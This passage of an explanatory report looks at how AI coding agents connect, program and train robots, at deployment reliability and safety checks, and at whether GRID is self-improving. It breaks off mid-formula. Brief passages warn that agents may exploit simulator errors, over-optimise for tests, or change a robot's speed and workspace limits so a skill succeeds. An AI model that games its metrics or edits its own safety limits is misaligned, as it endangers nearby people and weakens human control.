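Researchers have used language models to program robots since at least *Code as Policies* (2022), in which a model wrote short Python programs that called perception and movement functions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that these programs succeeded 80% of the time on long, unfamiliar tasks, compared with 64% for a planner that used ordinary language. In *Eureka* (2023), a model wrote reward functions, and software trained a policy with each one to see which worked best. Researchers began seriously using general-purpose coding agents such as Claude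 Code with robots only in 2026.

In March, *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported the first large test of how much AI agents depend on human-made tools. It gave 12 language models seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. In some trials the models could call complete routines that people had written, while in others they had only the parts, such as a segmentation model and a solver that calculates joint angles. The models succeeded more often when the routines did more for them. With only the parts and one try, no model matched the human experts, whose programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average.

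The gap narrowed when the models could see what had happened and try again. Fu and colleagues added a second model that described in words how the scene had changed after each attempt. They also built a library of nine useful functions from the models' own successful programs. With these additions, and several models proposing code in parallel, the agent matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison favours the agent because it could revise its program during a trial, while the experts' programs ran only once. But revising a program quickly is a real advantage of agents, and the experiment also shows that they can build some of a skill library themselves.

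By September, the best model hardly needed the extra tools. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five simulated kitchen tasks, including opening a fridge and moving an object from a counter to a drawer. Each agent had up to eight hours to practise and write code before a test in kitchens it hadn't seen. One version supplied cameras and basic robot commands, much like the condition in which all three agents failed in 2025. Another added a segmentation model, movement routines and Contact-GraspNet, the grasp planner GRID used. Most models scored higher and cost less with the additions. GPT-6 Astra did well without them and gained little from them, sometimes doing slightly worse when it had them.

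*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) similarly reports that stronger models did better when they commanded the arm directly than when they used added routines for grasping and placing. They also coped better with missing sensors, partly by moving to get a better view.

These results weaken General Robotics' 2025 argument, at least for the strongest models, but a skill library can still be useful. Calling a skill can take far fewer tokens than having a large language model work out every movement. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robotics company Galbot, GPT-6 Astra used 1.13 billion tokens over 50 simulated tasks when it controlled the robot directly. It used 625 million, about 45% fewer, when it could hand some of the movement to Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

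Speed is an even better reason to keep separate skills. In one of Galbot's tests, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator paused during every call, but a real robot would have fallen over during the first one. GRID's choice to run walking and other fast control on the robot still looks right.

### What can agents do with a robot's own sensors?

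Agents have sometimes done very well at controlling simulated robots directly. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks where the robot has to remember something it saw earlier. The model succeeded in 92% of 800 attempts, compared with 61% for the best trained policy on the public leaderboard. The simulator was again paused while the model computed.

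On RoboDojo, a harder and more varied set of tasks, the same model scored only 22%. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that this was still three percentage points better than the best public policy. GPT-6 Astra was ahead on open-ended and unfamiliar tasks, but behind on precision, memory and long tasks. The different results on memory suggest that an agent's score depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose.

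The broadest test so far, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,156 simulated tasks and 47 robots. Each agent could decide whether to steer the robot step by step, write a program or train a policy. The researchers reported results for 456 hard tasks, leaving out those they judged easy or that a smaller model had already solved, so the scores are lower than they would be on a typical mix. GPT-6 Astra came first among eight agents, with 34%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25% and Gemini 4 Argon 24%. The tests didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the two leaders in Playground's index.

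Wang and colleagues then investigated why agents that do well with full access to a simulator do badly with a robot's sensors. They gave GPT-6 Astra different kinds of help on 391 of the tasks.

| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| The robot's sensors, usually with no second chance | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
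| Sensors, exact states and unlimited resets | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Being able to reset the task helped the agent more than knowing exactly where everything was. In two-thirds of the successes with resets, the agent had returned to a saved point partway through the task, so it could practise the hard part without repeating the rest.

This is encouraging for Auto Engineering, which also relies on rehearsal in simulation. But the simulation has to be accurate. Wang and colleagues' agents rehearsed in the same simulated scene they were tested on, whereas General Robotics' agents would have to build their own simulation of a customer's laboratory bench.

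Precise work suffered most when agents had only the sensors instead of full access to the simulator. Their failure rate rose from 34% to 80% on the assembly steps they reached, but only from 23% to 35% on placing objects. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to fit the front guard onto a fan while holding it at least 36 degrees out of line, although it had to be within 5 degrees to fit, and kept pushing, which moved the whole fan. Pouring from a test tube is probably one of the harder steps too, because the robot has to follow a precise path while the liquid moves.

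The software around the model, called the harness, also made a difference. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the tasks in Codex, its developer's own harness, but only 22% in Claude Code, where it needed an adapter. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, by contrast, found that the choice of model mattered far more than any change to the harness. Both findings can be right because the two groups changed different parts of the harness. A company like General Robotics can't train a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, but it can improve its harness, and a 12-point gain would be worthwhile.

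Factories often need several robots to work together. In *RoboTeam* (2026), agents controlled groups of simulated arms that kept moving while the agents planned. The two best models completed 28 and 27 of 36 tasks. Weaker models sometimes kept retrying a failed action instead of trying something else. One arm controlled by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 51 grasps in a row.

### Can agents train a policy?

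So far, agents have mostly steered robots or written programs for them. Training robots is a separate skill that agents rarely choose to use. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,489 attempts and found only six in which an agent had trained a policy.

Training a robot can work better than writing its movements by hand, as a simulated football match shows. The agent had to control two humanoid robots joint by joint, so it first needed a way to make them walk. In one version, the researchers supplied a graphics processor, a reinforcement-learning library and an example of how to train. Most agents then trained a policy, though only four of the 20 attempts won. Without these tools, agents wrote the walking motion by hand, and all 20 attempts lost or drew. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a trained policy and lost 3–13 with its hand-written one. A platform that supplies training tools, as GRID does, can therefore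 greatly improve an agent's results.

Ma and colleagues studied training more closely, giving agents four hours to develop robot models like π0.5 on a much smaller scale, with practice tests to check their progress. In 29 of 36 sessions, the final model beat the agent's first attempt. When the final test used tasks the agents could rehearse, the practice score predicted the result to within five percentage points.

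When the exam added disturbances that the agents hadn't seen, scores fell by 19 points on one set of tasks and 41 on the other. Several agents had predicted this and practised on disturbances they invented, but none prevented the drop entirely. GRID's navigation experiment had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Agents are good at improving whatever the test measures, so a pouring skill that scores 95% in an agent's own simulation might score much less with an unfamiliar beaker or brighter lights.

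### ENPIRE: agents that experiment on real robots

After a robot spills a test tube on a real bench, someone has to refill the tube, put it back and decide whether the attempt worked, whereas a simulator can restore the tube instantly. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley had AI agents automate this work and then use the automated process to train real robots. The news story about agents that taught robots to install graphics processors (GPUs) and cut zip-ties describes this experiment.

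ENPIRE has four modules, whose initials make up the name:

- **Environment (EN).** Agents write the code that puts the objects back and judges each attempt, within safety limits on the robot's movement.
- **Policy Improvement (PI).** Agents choose a method and train or program the policy.
- **Rollout (R).** The robots try the policy while the software records video, movements and results.
- **Evolution (E).** Agents study the records, read research papers and change the training code. When several robots work in parallel, their agents can copy ideas from one another.

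For the GPU task, the agents' reset program finds the motherboard, grips the GPU, pulls it from its slot and carries it to a parking position. The robot can then practise the insertion again without going through the easier steps. For the zip-tie task, another agent wrote a program that checks whether the strap has passed through the head. The program uses two cameras because one view can be misleading, and the agent got it to run in under 150 milliseconds.

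The other two tasks were Push-T, the block-pushing test, and inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes. The agents could use any method, including imitation, reinforcement learning and ordinary code. They reached 99% success on Push-T, pin insertion and cutting zip-ties. For the GPU task, Xiao and colleagues report only "a high success rate".

This 99% is a success rate, and has nothing to do with the 99% cut in training time in Koetsier's headline. It is also more generous than it looks, because the robot could try eight times before an attempt counted as a failure. If each try succeeded with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in eight would be

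1 − (1 − p)⁸

which reaches 99% when *p* is only about 44%. Real tries aren't independent, because the robot can react to what went wrong. Xiao and colleagues argue that such recovery is part of being reliable, which is fair. A robot can try a pin again without harm, but a laboratory robot that spills a sample on its first try can't pour it again.

One agent took a little over an hour and a half on pin insertion, and eight agents with eight robots took about 40 minutes. The agents reached a 100% success rate sooner than a leading method in which people help the robot while it learns. The target was 50 successes in a row, which is a demanding standard for robotics research, though a policy that works 94% of the time would meet it about once in 20 tries.

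In the pin experiment, as in ordinary research, many ideas failed and a few mattered. The most valuable idea was to keep the policy close to recorded examples while the robot learned by trial and error, which raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later changes, such as processing the data in different-sized batches, added about a point each.

ENPIRE also offers some support for General Robotics' claim that its platform learns from earlier jobs. After the pin task, the agents wrote down what they had learned, and new agents used those notes to succeed at inserting GPUs, without the earlier data or trained models. ENPIRE tested this transfer only once, between two similar insertion tasks, so it doesn't show how well notes about pins would help with a less similar task such as pouring.

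Real robots were much harder for AI agents than simulated ones. Xiao and colleagues compared three agents. All three solved Push-T in simulation, the faster two in about two hours, but two of the three failed on the real robot. The three agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, which all now have more capable successors, so a repeat would probably go better. But friction and slipping will still vary from one attempt to the next, and an agent can't make a real robot run faster than real time.

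People did less work than usual, but still a good deal. They built eight identical stations with two arms each. For each task, they collected a few minutes of video of successes and failures, set the accuracy and speed that the checking program had to reach, and gave feedback on the agents' work. The agents then improved the policies without human intervention, and the published training times cover this second stage. The paper's acknowledgments also list five people who operated the robots. With all of that work included, a new skill would take considerably longer than 40 minutes.

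### Can agents tell whether a skill works?

ENPIRE depends entirely on the program that judges each attempt. If that program counts failures as successes, the agents will train the robot to fail. Li and colleagues think reliable checking is becoming the main limit on agents that write robot programs, because writing the programs now takes little effort.

An easy way to build a checker is to show a vision-language model pictures of the result and ask whether the robot succeeded. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark of 13 such checkers, in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a checker recognises successes and how often it recognises failures, and guessing would score 0.5.

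Suppose the robot poured correctly 90 times out of 100, and GRID used a checker that was right 77% of the time on both good and bad pours. The checker would catch about eight of the ten bad pours, but it would also reject about 21 good ones. Nearly three-quarters of the failures it reported would be false alarms, so the agents would spend most of their time repairing a skill that had worked.

A checker built for one task can do much better. ENPIRE's pin checker combines the camera's view with the gripper's height and the force on the gripper. An agent can write such a checker, but someone has to tell the agent what counts as success. In another study that Li and colleagues describe, about a quarter of an agent's failed attempts involved a success rule that the instructions had left out or contradicted.

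### How plausible are GRID's times?

The company's claim that onboarding can take as little as two hours is easy to believe. *RIO* (2026) describes a similar job in which Claude Code connected a new arm, the AgileX PiPER, to a software framework for robots. The agent wrote 420 lines of driver and configuration code in 9.2 minutes without human help. Wiring and mounting the arm took people about 40 minutes, so the whole job took less than an hour.

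The researchers tested the connection by having a person stack cups with the remote-controlled arm. A person can correct for a badly calibrated camera, so the test didn't show that the arm was ready to work alone. GRID's two hours also have to cover calibration, but there is enough time left for that. The agent had the framework's existing code and the manufacturer's development kit to work from, and a robot with poor documentation would take longer. Hardware set-up took more than four-fifths of the time, and better coding agents won't speed that up.

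Agents already do something very similar to model ingestion. *Nautilus* (2026) presents an add-on for Claude Code that users can ask to test a particular robot model on a particular benchmark. It writes the connecting code for both, compares their inputs and outputs, and runs a quick test. The example doesn't include a time, but 20 minutes seems reasonable for a well-documented model.

Skill transfer is harder to judge because the difficulty depends on how different the robots are. Agents can adapt to a new place. In *WetRobo* (2026), a coding agent completed three basic tasks in a biology laboratory, involving a Petri dish, a cap and a door. It also completed the cap task in a second laboratory, where a policy trained on examples from the first one failed. The agent reused code from earlier tasks, much as GRID is supposed to. But GRID's skill transfer is between robots with different form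 factors. An hour and a half is plausible for transferring an object detector, but much less so for transferring a pouring skill.

New skills are the most ambitious part of Auto Engineering, and Nvidia's latest tools may help with them. At the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, Nvidia presented Isaac Lab 3.0, a version of its robot-training software that lets agents set up the simulated environments. Docca describes one early user, MicroAGI, whose agents build and calibrate simulations in which a robot learns to swap Ethernet cables. General Robotics says its own simulation harness does something similar, and MicroAGI's work suggests that the approach is practical, though Docca gives no success rate for the cable swaps.

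Nvidia's new robot model, GR00T 2, could shorten the job further. According to Docca, it averaged 71% success on 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Without demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once, a much easier standard to meet. Agents can call the model's skills in sequence and recover from errors. If a few demonstrations are often enough, taking two days to create and deploy a new skill isn't extraordinary, and may even be slow for simple skills.

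Agents can now do much of the software work in all four jobs, from writing drivers to running training experiments. People still install the hardware, decide what counts as success and provide examples of it. They also have to make sure the agents' tests resemble the customer's site, which takes longest for precise tasks such as pouring. General Robotics' best-case times are therefore plausible for well-documented robots and tasks that tolerate some error.

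The claim that AI cut robot training time by 99% has much less support. ENPIRE comes closest to testing it. Its agents trained a robot faster than a method that relies on human help, but the experiments still depended on work done by people.

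## Do such robots work reliably and safely once deployed?

General Robotics has published how quickly GRID can set up a robot, but not how often customers' robots succeed or how many hours those robots have run. The best available evidence is the few public facts about GRID's customers and the records of similar robots elsewhere.

### Who uses GRID?

HTX, the Singapore agency, is the only customer that has published an account of its work with GRID. *How Dimension X Cohort 5 start-ups are building the next generation* (Yap, 2025) says the agency's robotics centre tested the platform from March to July 2025 in a start-up programme. HTX chose 11 companies from more than 270 applicants and gave each S$100,000 to develop its product further. The programme ended with live trials and proofs of concept, but Yap does not report which robots ran GRID or how well they performed.

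By September 2026, HTX had worked with General Robotics for a year and a half, but that period includes this trial, so it can't all have been routine use. HTX evidently found the trial useful enough to continue. General Robotics also seems to expect more work in Singapore. Six weeks before the Auto Engineering announcement, it advertised for people there to fit GRID to robots and lead customer deployments (General Robotics, *Robotics Engineer*, 2026).

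HTX is in no rush to put humanoid robots on duty. It expects its humanoid robotics centre's telepresence robots, which people control remotely, to be ready for operational use by mid-2027.

General Robotics does not name its other customers, which include carmakers, port operators, and energy and food companies. Koetsier's *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code* describes GRID as "currently deployed" with a top US carmaker, a major port operator and government agencies. "Deployed" could mean anything from one arm in a test bay to a hundred on a production line. The press release promises to move customers "from pilot to production faster", which suggests some are still running pilots.

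Revenue isn't enough to answer the question either. A few million dollars from a dozen customers averages a few hundred thousand dollars each, which could pay for a serious pilot or a small production system.

Neither Fanuc nor Galaxea, both partners that sell robots, describes a finished installation. Fanuc's manager praises "new AI-driven use cases". Galaxea's chief executive, Gao Jiyang, says the company is working with GRID to speed up deployments for carmakers, drug companies, clothing firms and governments.

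Even the pouring task seems to be an internal test. A caption in the press release places it in "a biolab", but according to GeekWire's caption, the lab belongs to General Robotics.

### From pilot to production

Large manufacturers take a long time to trust a new robot. BMW Group evaluates a robot on paper and in a laboratory, then tries it briefly under real production conditions before starting a pilot. AEON, a humanoid from the technology company Hexagon, had its first trial at BMW's Leipzig plant in December 2025. BMW planned a second trial for April 2026 and a pilot from that summer. Even if someone could connect AEON to the plant's systems in two hours, the process would still take most of those months.

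At BMW's American plant in Spartanburg, the humanoid robot Figure 02 placed sheet-metal parts for welding over a ten-month period. AutoInformed's *BMW Expands Factory Use of Humanoid Robots* reports that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. That is a contribution to a working factory, but the car count doesn't measure how often the robot placed a part correctly or needed help. In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced a project with the next model, Figure 03, in a new job at the same plant.

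Large numbers in headlines can also describe plans. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes an agreement between the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik, which have worked together since 2024. Their next trials start in 2027, and the first deployment should follow late that year. Up to 1,000 robots would arrive over four years if they meet agreed targets for productivity and safety.

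Formic, which rents robots to factories, is a good example of production use. Dina reports that Formic has hundreds of robots in more than 100 American facilities, with over 750,000 hours of live production and 99.6% uptime. The robots stack pallets, pack cases and load machines, and each has a specific task. At 99.6% uptime, a robot that works 16 hours a day is out of action for just under four minutes a day.

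Uptime measures only whether a robot is available, so a robot that drops every tenth box could have perfect uptime. But 97% of Formic's customers renew, and they presumably would not keep paying for such a robot. General Robotics could publish the same three numbers (hours, uptime and renewals) without naming a customer.

### Which jobs can robots already do?

In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks. It considered only robots that sense their surroundings and decide what to do without human control. This excludes most of today's factory robots, which repeat fixed movements.

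| Stage | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| In production | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| In pilots | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
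| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Roboticists interviewed by Epoch AI said that robots that pick items or unload boxes in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. These tasks are simple, and the owner can arrange the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows products, also requests human help when it can't handle an item.

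Navigation is generally easier for robots than handling objects. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also doesn't require a robot to control how hard it presses on objects, so simulations of it match reality better. Among GRID's customers, an energy company might use a four-legged robot to inspect pipes, and a port might use a drone to look for damage. Both deployments could be useful and reliable, but they would be poor evidence that a robot using GRID can pour from a test tube.

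Watering plants is the task on Epoch AI's list that is closest to pouring. In one demonstration, a humanoid poured water onto the leaves and spilled some on the floor. Pouring in a laboratory is easier in some ways, because the bench doesn't move and the glassware comes in standard sizes, but spills are much less acceptable there.

Success rates also depend on how varied the objects are. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human help. Physical Intelligence reported 95% on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots averaged about 52% on difficult household tasks that included opening a lock with a key.

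In October 2026, two-armed robots from the German company Sereact began sorting returned clothes for the online shop Zalando at warehouses in Germany and Poland. Popa (2026), in *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe*, explains that the robots don't need to be trained on each product. Returned clothes arrive crumpled and badly packed, so sorting them is much harder than folding identical napkins. Staff supervise the stations, deal with exceptions and check quality, so the robots can be useful even if they make some mistakes.

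Robots are still much less reliable in homes. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Better data brought a big improvement, but few people would keep a robot that fails this often.

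### Why fast setup does not make a robot reliable

Auto Engineering shortens the time before a robot's first attempt at a job, whereas reliability depends on the thousands of attempts after that. Suppose a factory robot has to find a part, grasp it, carry it, insert it and check the result, and each of these five skills works 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

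0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Now suppose the robot notices every failure and may retry each skill once. A skill then fails only if both attempts do, so it works 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the time, and the job succeeds with probability

0.9975⁵ ≈ 0.99

The next table shows what happens when those generous assumptions fail, for a robot assumed to do one job a minute for 16 hours a day, or 960 jobs a day.

| Retry conditions | Jobs that succeed | Failed jobs per day |
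| --- | --- | --- |
| No retries | 77.4% | 217 |
| One independent retry per skill, every failure detected | 98.8% | 12 |
| The same, but the robot detects only 77% of failures | 93.5% | 63 |
| Every failure detected, but half of them happen again on the retry | 87.5% | 120 |

In the last row, the other half of the retries succeed 95% of the time, as before. If each failed job takes a worker five minutes to sort out, the robot with perfect detection and independent retries needs an hour of help a day, while the robot with no retries needs 18 hours, so giving the job to a person would be easier than using that robot.

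Failures often repeat because their cause, such as a shiny part or a worn gripper, is still there. A retry is more likely to work if the robot changes something, such as its viewing angle or its grip.

Skills can also fail together. If someone knocks the camera out of position, the robot may misjudge where to grasp the part, where to insert it and whether it went in. This makes the first row of the table too pessimistic, because if all five skills failed on the same 5% of jobs, the other 95% would succeed. But retries would then almost never help, because the camera would still be in the wrong place.

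It also takes time to establish that a skill is reliable, however quickly an agent wrote it. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least a fraction *p* of the time, a tester who sees no failures needs *n* successes, where

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

Demonstrating 99% reliability takes about 300 successes in a row, and demonstrating 99.9% takes about 3,000. At a minute per test pour, one robot would need five hours for the first standard and 50 hours for the second, which is longer than the two days in which General Robotics says it can create and deploy a new skill. The company could divide the pours among several robots, but 3,000 pours with the same tube under the same lamp would show little about how well the skill works with other tubes and lamps.

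### Why skills that work in simulation fail on hardware

Most of those tests could be run in simulation, which Nvidia's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends for large-scale evaluation because real tests are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. This works as long as the simulation's inaccuracies don't matter to the task.

Contact between objects is hard to simulate accurately. Friction depends on dust, moisture and wear, and a small difference can decide whether a gripper holds a glass tube or lets it slide. Engineers often vary the friction and weight during training, as Kalaria and colleagues did, so that the policy doesn't rely on one exact value. That helps if the real value falls within the range, but not with effects the simulator leaves out, such as a cable tugging on the robot's wrist.

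Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. Engineers can add random noise to a simulated depth image, but a real depth camera sees through glass every time, and random noise doesn't reproduce a consistent error like that.

Delays are easy to overlook. Suppose the robot tilts the tube by 25 degrees per second, and its measurement of the liquid arrives 120 milliseconds late, which was GRID's average delay for remote segmentation on its fastest processor. The tube turns another three degrees before the robot can react. For a tube 15 centimetres long with a radius of 0.75 centimetres, tilting from 76 to 79 degrees lowers the liquid depth at which it stops pouring by

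0.75 × (tan 79° − tan 76°) ≈ 0.85 centimetres

That is about 1.5 millilitres of extra liquid in the beaker. A simulator that delivers each image instantly would never show the problem. An engineer who knows about the delay can easily add it to the simulation, or avoid the problem by making the robot tilt more slowly.

AI agents can widen the gap between simulation and reality by over-optimising for the simulator. An agent that tries hundreds of versions of a skill keeps the one with the best score, even if that score comes from a simulator error. For example, if the simulated liquid never clings to glass, the agent may choose a very slow pour. Real liquid poured slowly tends to run down the outside of the tube.

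The best way to check a simulator is to run several versions of a skill both in simulation and on the robot. If the versions that do well in simulation also do well on the robot, engineers can rely on the simulator when choosing between future versions.

Even a perfect match on the first day may not last. Gripper pads wear down, a supplier changes the plastic on a bottle, and afternoon sun reaches the bench in winter. A platform that monitors its robots, as General Robotics says GRID does, could catch these changes earlier than a one-off acceptance test. Monitoring may be a more valuable part of Auto Engineering than the fast setup.

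### What stops bad code from moving a robot?

A faulty robot skill can waste time or injure somebody. *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* describes several checks between a language model and a moving robot, and the robot's own limits add another. Each check catches some errors and misses others.

| Check | An error it can stop | An error it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation test | The arm swings into the bench | Someone has moved the bench since |
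| Restricted robot commands | The agent's code drives a motor directly | A permitted command moves the gripper towards a person's hand |
| Typed outputs | The agent writes a word where the robot needs a position | The position is valid but wrong |
| Critic agent | The plan forgets to close the gripper | Both agents misread the manual in the same way |
| Limits on the robot's speed, force and workspace | The arm moves too fast or too far | The arm slowly pours the wrong chemical |
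| Human approval | A step looks dangerous | The person can't see the fault, or has stopped looking |

Typed outputs require the agent to answer in a fixed format, so the software can reject a malformed command before anything moves. This check is easy to overestimate because a command can be correctly formatted and still not be sensible.

General Robotics argues that its restricted commands also make robots safer. Without GRID's help, the coding agents the company tested resorted to controlling individual joints, which it considers more likely to be unsafe. That is plausible, because a command such as `move_to` can contain checks that a raw joint command lacks. But the test measured whether the programs worked, not how many dangerous movements each kind of command allowed.

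Readable plans help people catch mistakes. In *Agentic Architectures for Robotics*, the company asked GRID to pick up a cup that had a drinks can on top. A vision-language model detected the can, and the agent planned to move it first. An engineer could review and approve this plan before the arm moved. But if the model had missed the can, a plan to lift the cup would still have looked reasonable. The company acknowledges that errors in individual skills spread to the overall plan, and suggests checking each skill's output.

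In the test where a Unitree G1 humanoid fetched a bag of crisps, General Robotics' staff manually approved each step when the robot switched between skills, because the G1 has no effective emergency stop. A humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who cut it, whereas a robot arm can usually lock its joints and hold still.

Having a person approve every step was sensible for a demonstration, but it is impractical for a robot in regular use. A robot that does 960 jobs a day with five steps each would need 4,800 approvals a day, and the person giving them would soon stop reading the requests. It makes more sense for people to approve each new skill and its limits, then let the robot work within them.

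Factories already have safeguards that work equally well whether a person or GPT-5 wrote the robot's code. SemiAnalysis' *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* lists emergency stop buttons, light curtains (beams that stop the robot when someone crosses them) and enclosed cells that keep other things out of the robot's way. For a fixed arm, such as the one pouring from a test tube, these safeguards remove much of the danger. Even Vulcan, which handles a huge range of products, works in an area without people.

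A humanoid that walks around a warehouse can't stay in a cell, so it has to detect people itself. Nvidia sells a safety system for this, called Halos, which Agility is building into the human detection for its humanoid, Digit. This is functional safety, the branch of engineering that aims to ensure a machine's protective systems still work, or fail safely, when something breaks.

The cloud is poorly suited to detecting people. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers 37 centimetres before GRID's remote object detector responds on the fastest processor, and 1.1 metres on the slowest. The robot then needs more time to stop, so it is essential that GRID keeps emergency fallbacks on the robot.

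Auto Engineering creates another risk, because its agents configure the robots. If an agent can change a robot's speed limit or workspace to make a skill succeed, those limits no longer protect anyone from the agent's mistakes. The safest arrangement is a separate safety controller that the agents can read but not edit. General Robotics' press release does not specify which settings its agents can change.

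A shared library can also spread a bug quickly, because a single update could reach every connected robot. Updating one robot first, then a few more, would take longer but limit the damage.

### Rules for software that changes after installation

Safety rules for robots were developed for machines that an engineer programs, tests and then rarely changes, but GRID's agents are supposed to keep revising the robots' skills.

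ISO 10218:2025, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the application built around it. A GRID skill can change the application without changing the robot. For example, a laboratory arm may use the same code and movements to pour acid as it does to pour water, but spilling acid is dangerous. The new task therefore needs a risk assessment that covers the liquid, the gripper and the people nearby. The integrator normally does this, and General Robotics is an authorised integrator for Fanuc's robots.

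The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers software changes more directly. A digital change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard, or increases an existing risk, in a way that calls for new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including showing that the machine is still safe.

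That definition excludes updates that the manufacturer planned for and included in its original risk assessment, so a company like General Robotics has good reason to decide in advance what its agents may change. For the pouring robot, the approved range might cover any tube up to a certain size, a few harmless liquids, a maximum speed and a marked area of the bench. Agents could then rewrite the skill any number of times within that range, but switching to acid would need a new assessment.

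The regulation also covers machines whose behaviour evolves by itself. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. An independent body must assess any self-evolving machine learning system that performs a safety function, such as detecting people. Manufacturers must also ensure that each version of the safety software uploaded after a machine's sale can be traced for five years after the upload.

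GRID's records link each request to the plan, the code and the robot's actions, which would help with this tracing. The rules are harder to reconcile with a loop that runs continuously and selects its next change automatically. General Robotics could keep most of the loop's speed by letting agents revise ordinary skills freely and sending any change that affects safety to a person. But an agent might not recognise that a change affects safety, so where possible, fixed software outside the agent's control should decide which changes go to a person.

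## Is this AI improving itself?

GRID improves with use, and AI agents do much of the work of improving it. But the language models behind those agents come from other companies, and nothing General Robotics has announced makes those models more capable.

GRID does something useful but more ordinary than recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build a better one still. Some descriptions of GRID suggest recursive self-improvement. In its press release, General Robotics (2026) wrote that GRID "continuously improves itself" and has "intelligence that compounds", and Koetsier wrote in *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code* that it "learns recursively".

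### Four kinds of improvement

AI can write a product's code. If Claude writes a new version of a word processor, the word processor gets better but Claude doesn't.

A platform can store lessons for reuse. An agent that can look up a known fault starts the next job better informed, but it is no better at solving problems that the stored lessons don't cover.

Agents can train new robot policies, but this usually doesn't improve the agents themselves. A new policy may make the robot better at pouring, but a pouring policy can't write a driver or plan the next training run. One exception is a policy that puts test tubes back in their rack, which would let the robot practise unattended and so speed up the training of other policies.

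AI can also build a more capable version of the model that does the work, and the better model then does the next round of work. Only this feedback loop is recursive self-improvement in the full sense.

| What General Robotics or Koetsier claims about GRID | Kind of improvement |
| --- | --- |
| AI wrote 80% of its code | AI writing a product's code |
| Agents connect new robots and add new AI models | Mostly AI writing a product's code |
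| Every robot, task and failure adds to the knowledge graphs | Storing lessons for reuse |
| Later skills deploy faster than the first | Storing lessons for reuse |
| Agents create skills in simulation and revise them after failures | Training new policies, or writing code if the skill needs no policy |
| GRID improves as AI models improve | None of the four, when other companies improve the models |

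None of the claims about GRID involve building a better language model. In its published tests, GRID has run mostly on OpenAI's models. The press release does not name the current supplier, but a company of this size probably could not train a competitive model itself. When OpenAI releases a better model, GRID and its competitors can immediately use it to do better engineering work.

GRID would be part of a full self-improvement loop only if its robots' records helped train the next language model. General Robotics has not announced any such arrangement, and its promise to protect customers' data would complicate one.

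In a middle case, an agent could improve its own harness, for example by rewriting the tool descriptions it reads or the tests it runs. The same language model would do better work, including on new problems. The gains could be large, judging by how much GPT-6 Astra's score varied between harnesses in Wang and colleagues' tests. This would be real self-improvement, but limited, because even the best harness can't make up for everything the model doesn't know. General Robotics hasn't said whether GRID's agents do this.

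How much the agents decide for themselves also matters. Anthropic describes three levels among its staff: junior employees fix a specified fault, more experienced ones work out how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. General Robotics says GRID is "always reasoning over what must be built, tested, fixed, or improved next". That sounds like the senior level, though deciding which robot fault to fix next is much narrower than deciding how to build a better AI model.

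### What would make the gains compound?

Gains compound if each round of work speeds up the next by a proportion that does not shrink. Gains from a library of fixes usually don't compound, because the library helps only with problems that come up again.

Suppose GRID's agents need 20 hours to create a skill for their first customer. Two of those hours go on things peculiar to that customer, and 18 go on problems that other customers will have too. After each job, the library holds enough new fixes to halve the time that the shared problems take. Job number *n* then takes

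2 + 18 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ hours

Now suppose there is no library, but each job improves the agent itself, so that it does everything 20% faster next time. Job number *n* then takes

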